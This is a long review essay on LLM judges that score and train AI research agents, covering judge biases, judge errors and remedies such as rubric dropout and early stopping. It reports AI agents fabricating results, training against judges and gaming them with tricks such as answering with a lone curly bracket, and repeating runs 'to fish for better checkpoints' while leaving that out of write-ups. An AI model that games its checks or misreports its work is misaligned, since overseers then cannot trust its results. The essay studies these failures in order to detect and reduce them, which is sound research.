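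A judge that cannot tell papers apart will appear to favour LLM-assisted papers if human reviewers score those papers lower. Human reviewers gave human-written papers an average of 5.12 and LLM-assisted papers 4.15. A judge that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those averages by 1.38 and 2.35 points. GPT-4o's scores exceeded those of human reviewers by 1.62 and 2.25 points. A fair test of this bias has to compare papers that experts rate equally.

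Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found signs that LLM judges have a real preference for papers written entirely by language models. They had an agent write a paper on the topic of each of 100 human-written ICLR papers. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the agent's papers higher than the human ones on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. The agent had run no experiments and had only predicted their results.

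The team then took 15 pairs in which the judge had strongly preferred the agent's paper and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who had written which paper. These readers preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the agent's in 10, with 3 ties. There are too few judgements to show that people prefer the human papers, but the results don't support the judge's preference.

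Writing style may explain much of the gap. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text of human papers without changing the results, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase about as large as the gap. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that changes in language alone can affect an LLM's review.

A paper's topic also affects its score. Li and colleagues paired papers about the failures or risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers. The three judges scored the papers about failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Training a research agent on such a judge would discourage it from doing that kind of work. Judges can also favour famous authors and elite institutions, according to studies cited in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), but a developer can prevent this by removing the names.

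### Convincing papers with no experiments behind them

A more serious fault is that LLM judges can accept fabricated research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an agent write papers with invented results and gave them to three LLM reviewers, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. They set a pass mark of 7 out of 10 so that the panel would accept roughly the same share of real ICLR papers as the conference did (32%). The panel accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent presented them. With a slightly lower pass mark, it accepted 49% to 82%.

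At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers. But o3, which raised most of these concerns, still gave passing scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini the figure was 50% to 100%, though it flagged so few papers that these percentages are based on a small sample. An agent trained only on the scores would learn nothing from the written concerns.

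Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The first required every review to state whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The additional warnings did not make the panel stricter, though some of the additional papers it accepted may have been real ones that deserved it.

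The second remedy was to drop the review and ask the models only whether the paper was fabricated. This time o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones, compared with 82% and 45% under the first remedy. The other two models stayed close to chance under both remedies.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would at least connect the warning to the decision, but with o3's better set of flags, it would hold back almost half of the real papers.

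The experiment has no human comparison, and newer models may be better at spotting invented results. But even a better judge can only catch inventions that leave a trace in the text, such as implausible numbers or contradictory tables. If an agent invents exactly the results that an honest experiment would have produced, its paper can be identical to the honest one, and a judge that reads only the paper has no basis for scoring them differently. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) adds that polished writing has become a weaker sign of rigour now that it takes so little effort, and recommends that reviewers spend more of their time on code and data.

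### Letting the judge see the work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviewers with and without access to the work. Three agents each wrote 39 papers on topics across computer science. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, read only the papers. Then three coding agents reviewed each paper with access to its code, logs and results. Two of the researchers also inspected every paper and its files, and found three main kinds of failure:

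| Agent | Score from paper alone | Score with access to the work | Fabricated results (%) | Underpowered experiments (%) | Departures from the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31 | 26 | 18 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5 | 41 | 21 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77 | 82 | 33 |

"Fabricated results" covers any mismatch between the paper and its files, from invented numbers to a setting that differs from the code, so some cases may be carelessness. Underpowered experiments were too small to support a conclusion, for example because they used a single small dataset. Departures from the plan include comparisons the agent promised but never ran.

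Judged by its papers alone, Claude Code seemed about as good as human researchers. Its papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave to a representative mix of accepted and rejected ICLR papers. When the reviewer also had access to the work behind the papers, Claude Code's lead over Codex fell from 0.52 points to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

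The paper-only reviewer was also poor at telling accepted human-written papers from rejected ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. If the scores follow bell curves, a random accepted paper would score higher than a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points, but the comparison is unfair because the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

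The two kinds of review used different systems and instructions, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to access alone. Codex's papers lost 0.42 points although few of them had fabricated results, which suggests that the coding agents were harsher reviewers in general. They also seem to have penalised fabrication too little, because Kimi Code's papers lost almost exactly as much as Claude Code's even though they contained fabricated results more than twice as often.

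### What can be said for LLM judges

The evidence supports the view that a judge with access to the work will catch more problems, as long as it checks the files and its findings affect the score. The *InferenceBench* judge met both conditions and missed very little. But access does not guarantee good judgement on everything else. The Replica judge could rerun an agent's code, yet it agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance on disputed tasks. Zhang and colleagues also think their coding agents judged too generously.

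Human reviewers miss flaws too, such as the overlapping data in the AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% for Nature journals and 39% for ICLR, about as much as two humans' comments overlap. LLM judges may therefore be no worse than many people at reading papers. *FARS* (2026), which presents another automated research system, supplements expert reviews with an audit of each paper's files. Different reviewers may make different mistakes, which average out in a way that a single judge's quirks do not.

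The remaining defence of LLM judges is that noisy scores can still rank whole systems correctly. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the Automated Reviewer's scores rose as The AI Scientist used newer models, and the three agents above finished in the same order whether or not the reviewers could see the files. Averaging over many papers does reduce noise. With 39 papers per agent, Claude Code's lead of 0.52 points in the paper-only scores was about three times its standard error, so it was probably not due to chance. But most of that lead disappeared when the reviewers could see the files. Newer models may also do better research, write more persuasively, or both, and a judge that reads only the papers cannot tell which. Ranking whole systems correctly is also little help in training, where the judge must rank a few attempts by the same agent at the same task.

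### Tests to run before training

These tests cannot reveal faults that appear only once an agent is trained against the judge, but they are cheap compared with a training run:

- Score work that experts have already ranked, including some that is plainly bad, and check that the judge orders it better than chance and has a lower error than a constant score. Some of this work should be groups of attempts by the agent that will be trained.
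- If the judge compares attempts in pairs, swap their order and reword the question. The winner should stay the same.
- Have a language model rewrite an attempt without changing its results, and change any names on it. The score should hardly move.
- Compare the judge's scores for human and LLM-written work that experts, unaware of the source, rated equally.
- Edit a sound report so that it no longer matches its files, for instance by changing a result or describing an experiment that nobody ran. The score should fall sharply, and the unedited report should pass without a warning.
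- Include a few tasks that no honest agent could complete, which Wahi calls canary cases. If an attempt at one of them gets full marks, the agent has cheated and the judge has missed it.

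## What happens when an agent is trained against an LLM judge

Tests before training show how a judge scores work that hasn't been adapted to it. During training, the agent adapts its work to the judge's scores. After a few hundred updates, it mostly produces what the judge has scored highly, including anything scored highly by mistake. Two teams have trained research models this way and then asked human experts about the results. One model writes research plans, and the other, Faraday, reproduces published figures.

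### Training on rubrics taken from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained a language model to plan research. The model receives a goal and its constraints, then writes a plan of at most 750 words explaining what to do and how to test it. Nobody carries out the plans during training, because experiments are slow and expensive, and in medicine a bad plan could hurt people.

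The goals and rubrics come from published papers. One language model reads a paper, picks out an unfamiliar idea and describes the problem the researchers faced before they had the idea. It also writes a rubric of 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. Each paper yields up to three such tasks. A second model cuts each rubric to ten criteria and keeps the best task. Machine-learning papers alone supplied 6,872 training tasks. In a typical task, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Some of the criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover points that the goal leaves out and the planner has to supply, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

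The grader is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. A model can teach itself in this way because grading is easier than planning. The grader has the rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution, neither of which the planner sees. For each criterion, it lists which of seven general guidelines the plan breaks, for instance by being vague, unjustified or needlessly expensive. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. The reward is

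reward = criteria met / 10 − (1 if the plan breaks the format, otherwise 0)

A plan that meets seven of the ten criteria scores 0.7 if it is within the word limit and −0.3 if it is over. A plan that meets all ten but is too long scores 0, the same as a plan within the limit that meets none. Goel and colleagues added the penalty because plans grew much longer in early runs. Longer plans are more likely to touch on every criterion, and LLM judges tend to score longer plans higher anyway.

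In tests on a smaller model, training helped most when the grading used both the criteria specific to each paper and the general guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, judged that the model met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after. The figure after training was 20.9% without the paper-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate the summarised solutions, with no judge, lowered the figure from 12.0% to 3.4%.

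### What the experts thought

For the main test, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans that the larger model had written before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 goals:

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4 |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5 |
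| Which is better overall? | 70.0 |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7 |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4 |

When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The average score rose moderately, from 7.31 out of 10 to 7.89. The later conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

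This is good evidence that training against an LLM judge can improve research plans, because the experts had no part in the reward and the team consulted them only once, at the end. *COGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, supports the same conclusion. It trained two small models to write research methods, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, and two other judges then scored the results. On AI topics, reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 45.8 to 52.6, and experts preferred the trained models' methods 71% of the time.

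The last two rows of Goel and colleagues' table show a drawback. The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated, and the word limit did not restrict how many steps a plan could contain.

The team also had three stronger models compare the same pairs of plans. Their majority verdict matched the experts' majority 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.297. This agreement is too weak for a single verdict to be reliable.

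### A grade that kept rising

During training, Goel and colleagues tracked two grades on goals that the model had not trained on, one from the frozen copy that supplied the reward and one from Claude Sonnet 4. Both rose at first. After about step 120, the frozen copy's grade kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose as fast. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same kind of over-optimisation with reward models. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to rate them as more specific.

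The usual response is early stopping. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, grades each copy with a judge that isn't used for the reward, and keeps the copy with the best grade. Goel and colleagues kept the model from step 100. They would have had no reason to stop if they had looked only at the training grade.

Early stopping does not correct errors that begin early in training. One of the seven guidelines asks for plans that save cost and effort. Plans improved on this guideline throughout training according to the frozen copy's grades, but got worse according to Claude's. The experts agreed with Claude, finding the step 100 model's plans less feasible than those of the model it started from. The frozen copy could not detect the problem even though the rubric covered it.

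Claude was also an odd choice for deciding when to stop training. Its comparisons of whole plans agreed with the experts' majority only 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. GPT-5, another of the three stronger models, agreed 75% of the time. A grader can be poor at individual comparisons and still detect a trend across many plans, and the experts did prefer the model chosen using Claude's grades. But no expert saw plans from later in training, so nobody knows whether step 100 was the best place to stop.

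### How Faraday was trained

Falck and colleagues trained their agent, Faraday, on longer and messier work. Faraday starts from an open model with 27 billion parameters and can delegate programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each training step, it made eight attempts at each of 10 tasks drawn from a set of 242. Over 659 steps, it made about 53,000 attempts, and each task came up about 27 times. Every step included papers from different periods so that no period dominated an update. The team wanted Faraday to learn to replicate research in general, which it could not have learned by practicing on a few papers.

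Noise in the judge's scores was one threat to training, so the team averaged three judgements of each attempt.

Faraday's attempts were also long, at about 50 turns each. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn in an attempt the same credit, so the judge divided the credit among them. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 1.41 and two turns, one of 200 tokens and one of 800, and the judge gives the short turn three times the weight of the long one. The method scales the weights so that their average over all 1,000 tokens is 1, which makes them 2.14 and 0.71. Tokens in the short turn then get an advantage of 3.02, and those in the long turn get 1.01. In practice, more of the credit went to turns early and midway through an attempt, and to turns that handed work to Codex.

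There is fairly direct evidence that Faraday needed this division of credit. When the team continued training a late version of the model without it, the reward collapsed after 50 steps. But the first 489 steps had used uniform credit and a single judgement per attempt, so the need may have arisen only late in training or with longer tasks. Falck and colleagues introduced the three judgements at the same point as the division of credit but did not test removing them, so the case for them rests on the measured noise. The new settings did not guarantee stability either, since a version without Codex, trained from scratch with the settings of the final stage, collapsed after about 300 steps.

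A collapse of this kind is easier to deal with than over-optimisation because the training score falls, so the developer can see that something is wrong.

### What Faraday's results show

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. On the new tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and Faraday also used it as its coding tool.

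All of these scores came from the same judge that supplied the reward. They show that Faraday learned to satisfy that judge, including on papers from other fields, but not how much of the gain would remain if a different judge did the scoring.

Experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these all came from cases where the judge gave it a large lead. Falck and colleagues say the result therefore does not show whether experts prefer Faraday on average. An agent could win most of these comparisons and still lose most of the others.

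Some of the improvement looks like better science. One paper described a program that improves itself by evolving a population of agents, and the missing figure tested whether its improvements carried over to other models. Faraday ran the evolutionary search and tested the best agent it found. A rival skipped the search and tested a handwritten version of what it might have found. The team picked this example from the cases with the largest gaps in score, so it shows that Faraday can do this but not how often it does.

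The team also tried to get the same gain without training. Over 24 rounds, Claude rewrote Codex's instructions after reading Codex's earlier attempts and the judge's comments on them. Scores barely changed, so Faraday's lead probably does not come from a trick simple enough to describe in a prompt. Training can also instil unnoticed habits that raise a judge's scores, and this experiment could not rule them out.

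Researchers behind four of the original papers looked at Faraday's version of one of their figures. They praised a "nice and clever toy task design" and faithful code, but also found a test problem that was probably too easy, a poorly written passage and needlessly convoluted calculations.

### Is a judge harder to exploit than a fixed metric?

Falck and colleagues suggest that their approach may give an agent less reason to cheat. A benchmark's designer has to decide in advance how to measure success, which creates a fixed target, whereas a judge examining the whole attempt afterwards is, in their words, "a moving target". They add that it is not yet known whether this works at scale.

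An LLM judge can mark down a trick that nobody predicted. For example, the Replica judge marked down an agent that steered a network towards the expected result. A program that checked only the shape of the final curve would have accepted that result.

But the judge changes less than the phrase implies. It may look at different files in each attempt, but the underlying model stays the same, and so does the rubric for each task. If it scores long write-ups too highly, for example, it does so in all 53,000 attempts.

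Studies of models trained on other kinds of rubric show how much damage a consistent weakness can do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. A single judge supplied the reward, and three leading models from different companies graded the same answers for comparison. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and measured what share all three of the other judges rejected:

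| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge's most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

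The rubrics caused a second problem, which a better judge did not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid, so adding material nearly always raised the score.

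Goel and colleagues' results may show the same problem. Claude compared whole plans from the original model with plans from the models trained on medical papers and on recent preprints. It preferred the trained models' plans less than 30% of the time, even though its own rubric grades were used to select those versions. This evidence is weak, because the other two models in the panel preferred the trained versions.

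The Replica rubrics are better protected against this, since two of their five headings cover whether the experiment tested the right thing and whether the agent acted honestly. Faraday only matched Claude on those two headings. Its lead came from the other three: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, and use of the computing budget.

### Predicting which loophole an agent will find

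A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and training will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show how to predict which one it will find first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept absurd answers as correct, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce a trick like this only if the model produces it and the judge then accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates:

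exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs made 256 attempts per step. If a model uses a trick in 4% of attempts and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, the trick's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1 rewarded attempts per step. A trick used in 1% of attempts and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. Training should therefore favor the first trick, even though the judge accepts the second at three times the rate.

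The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure was the first to take hold. Using only how often the judge accepted each trick predicted the first one correctly in 6 of those runs, and using only how often the model tried each trick did so in 2. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge that was right about 98% of the time on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs, while one that was right about 93% of the time was exploited in only one of three.

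Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When honest attempts rarely succeed, a trick that fools the judge may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Training favours a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average attempt. For example, if the judge accepts a trick 60% of the time, the model learns to use it more when the judge accepts 20% of the group's attempts, and to avoid it when the judge accepts 80%.

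Blocking a known loophole delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the trick that had taken over before. A different trick then took over, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

A major limitation of these results is that Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to use the tricks, because the untrained model almost never did (19 cases in 174,760 answers). Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The model was also small, and the problems had whole-number answers. The researchers knew all 14 tricks in advance, but in a more natural setting, the model might first exploit a loophole that nobody had thought to measure.

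In research, though, tempting shortcuts are not rare. Agents that had never trained on Replica already wrote in results by hand or picked the best-looking point in training. A developer can count how often an agent takes such shortcuts before training, plant the same faults in other attempts and measure how often the judge misses them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) take a related approach. They deliberately give a judge known biases so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them and test methods for detecting it.

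The exposure formula also makes Falck and colleagues' suggestion more exact. A fixed program with a loophole accepts the trick every time. A judge that catches the trick in four cases out of five cuts its exposure to a fifth, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs the time before a trick took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Such a judge could therefore delay exploitation about fivefold, or prevent it if honest attempts are accepted more often than the trick. But style, length or confident claims can also affect a judge's scores, while a program that measures speed ignores them. Whether the judge is safer overall depends on how often it misses the shortcuts that the agent already takes, which has to be measured for each agent and judge.

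### Remedies

Hiding the rubric from the agent is easy, but it does not stop reward hacking. Goel et al. and Mahmoud et al. both hid their rubrics during training and still found over-optimisation. The agent gradually learns from its rewards what the judge scores highly, especially when many tasks share similar criteria.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change the target at every step by ignoring a random part of the rubric. All attempts at a task within a step face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the method needs no extra judging. Yang and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with a cheap judge and tracked quality with a stronger one on separate questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for their largest model:

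| Training | Best score (%) | Average over steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. The peak scores were nearly the same, so stopping at the peak would have helped far more than using dropout and training to the end. Dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. In the medical runs, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

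Random dropout works poorly when several criteria in a rubric measure the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a group. For research agents, dropping the integrity criterion can also let a fabricated result earn full marks at that step, so developers should probably exempt that criterion from dropout.

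*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to group criteria so that a model gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. Meeting easy criteria then can't make up for failing a critical one. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, which a developer could combine with dropout. Repair seems to address the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found more directly than dropout does, because dropping criteria at random cannot add a missing penalty for false statements.

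Using several judges, as is often suggested, helps only if the additional judges are good. In Goel and colleagues' study, the panel's majority verdict matched the experts 69% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 75% of the time. The margins of error were about nine points, so the difference could be chance, but the panel was not clearly better. A more ambitious idea is to have models debate the merits of an attempt before a judge decides, so that one model has a reason to point out what another has hidden. The training runs described here each used a single judge model, so they provide no evidence on whether debate would help.

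Using a stronger judge in training has the best quantitative support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut false credits to about a seventh and reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. But a stronger judge costs more, and a training judge has to score every attempt. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as their cheaper one, so they used it only every 20 steps, to check progress. Checking this often is enough for early stopping, and because the checks don't feed into the reward, the model has far less opportunity to learn the stronger judge's weaknesses.

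Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without it. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, this signal closely followed the scores from the three leading models and reached its best value within 100 steps of theirs. Because the signal depends on the rubric, it can't detect important omissions in the rubric.

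Goel and colleagues used Claude to watch over a much smaller model, and Falck and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge one with 27 billion parameters. No stronger judge exists for the most capable models, so Goel and colleagues conclude that a laboratory training its best model would need human experts to do the checking during development as well as at the end.

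## Checking a research agent by means it was not trained on

Once an agent has been trained to raise a score, that score is no longer good evidence of how well it does research. The score may have risen because the agent does better research or because it has learned what the judge overlooks. Faraday's scores from its own training judge fit either explanation. Distinguishing between them requires a check that was not used in training.

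The new check also has to make different mistakes. Suppose that a fault which gets past the training judge also gets past a second language model four times out of five. The second model would then catch only a fifth of the bad attempts that had fooled the first. For this reason, the more informative checks bring in people, a measured result or the agent's own code:

| Check | Who or what judges | Cost in a recent example | What a good result would show |
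|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper | Little for the developer, a few hours for each reviewer | The paper can pass for acceptable human work |
| Shadow evaluation | Authors of an unpublished paper on the same question | Six days and $3,000 of model credits per question, plus days of expert time | The agent made progress on an open question |
| Hidden human result | A program that measures the gain | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent | The agent can match a particular human discovery |
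| Direction set by a scientist | A language model applying the scientist's conditions | On average 14 hours of agent time and 28 minutes of judging per paper | The agent can carry out a project to a stated standard |
| Running the code | A program or a coding agent | About 15 minutes for three papers | The numbers are real and the method is the one described |

These checks all suit research that runs on a computer. In biology and medicine, the natural check is a laboratory experiment, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each experiment is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

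### Blind peer review

Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, announced that its second version had written the "first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer-review process". The team had submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions, and one passed review. At that rate, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. The trial therefore shows that the agent could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers were as good as the average submission.

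Outsiders can work this out only because the team disclosed the two failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are cheap to generate, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance, twenty submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

Even with a full count, a different committee might have decided differently. Reviewers also have only a few hours, and NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments without verifying every line. Human help can also make the result harder to interpret. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) reports one submission and one acceptance, at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026. That leaves no hidden failures,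 but researchers had worked alongside the system, so the acceptance is weak evidence of what it can do alone.

### Shadow evaluation

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject better, so they used shadow evaluations. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

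They ran two of these evaluations in 2026. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for graphics processors and full access to the web. These are the grades:

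| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall grade of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject".

The engineering was sound. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented processors that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who had made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and they were wrong. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues identify five things that went wrong after that:

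- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They dropped good hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few warning signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader called "a huge leap".
- They didn't solve problems creatively. When a reviewing tool criticised the design of an experiment, they added caveats to the paper and kept the design.
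- They didn't go back and start again, although their own reviewing subagent never once recommended acceptance.
- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the personas agent settled on a method after 5 of the 42 hours it had planned for exploration.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

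Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. An integrity check would have found little wrong with these two papers, so passing such a check does not show that the research is good.

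Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. These limitations matter less because the grades were not close to the acceptance line.

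The team gave the second question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. The software around the first agent is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

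Newer models may do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so a result like this one should be reported with its date.

### A human result the agent has not seen

An evaluator can avoid relying on graders' opinions by comparing the agent's result with a discovery that people have already made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which an agent must invent a new way of training a language model. The evaluators compare its improvement over a strong existing method with the improvement from a recent human invention that the agent has never seen. In the first round, the human invention was the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which trains a model on its own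 past mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task. Correcting for both, the evaluators lowered the figure to 15%, and the remaining gain seems to have come from existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

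Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought both agents had succeeded.

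The shadow evaluations found nothing like this. One plausible reason is that the InnovationEval agents were trying to raise a score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to write a convincing paper. However, the models and software also differed.

Two newer models did not fully solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of that method without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. For these models, the task tested whether they could implement a known idea, which is easier than coming up with one. A hidden result is useful only until it enters the training data, so evaluators will keep needing new ones.

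InnovationEval has so far used only one human result, a published success. Other researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might have missed it as well. To find out how far the agents are behind people in general, Epoch AI would have to give several researchers the same task and budget.

### Directions set by the original authors

Lee and colleagues cover more subjects in *Into the Unknown*, whose 15 directions range from plasma physics to materials science. The nine agents had no time limit, and the team relaunched them up to five times if their work was unfinished. Even so, none of the 135 papers met every condition:

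| Agent | Passed on integrity | Complete | Met the scientist's standard | Met at least 90% of that standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The headline result of zero is partly due to the strict rule that a paper must pass every item. An agent that passed each of 50 unrelated items 98% of the time would pass all 50 only 36% of the time. A paper could also fail for poor records alone, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked required material such as complete logs or a plan written before the final tests. But the science was often inadequate too, as 83 papers missed the scientist's targets and only 12 met even 90% of the scientist's standard.

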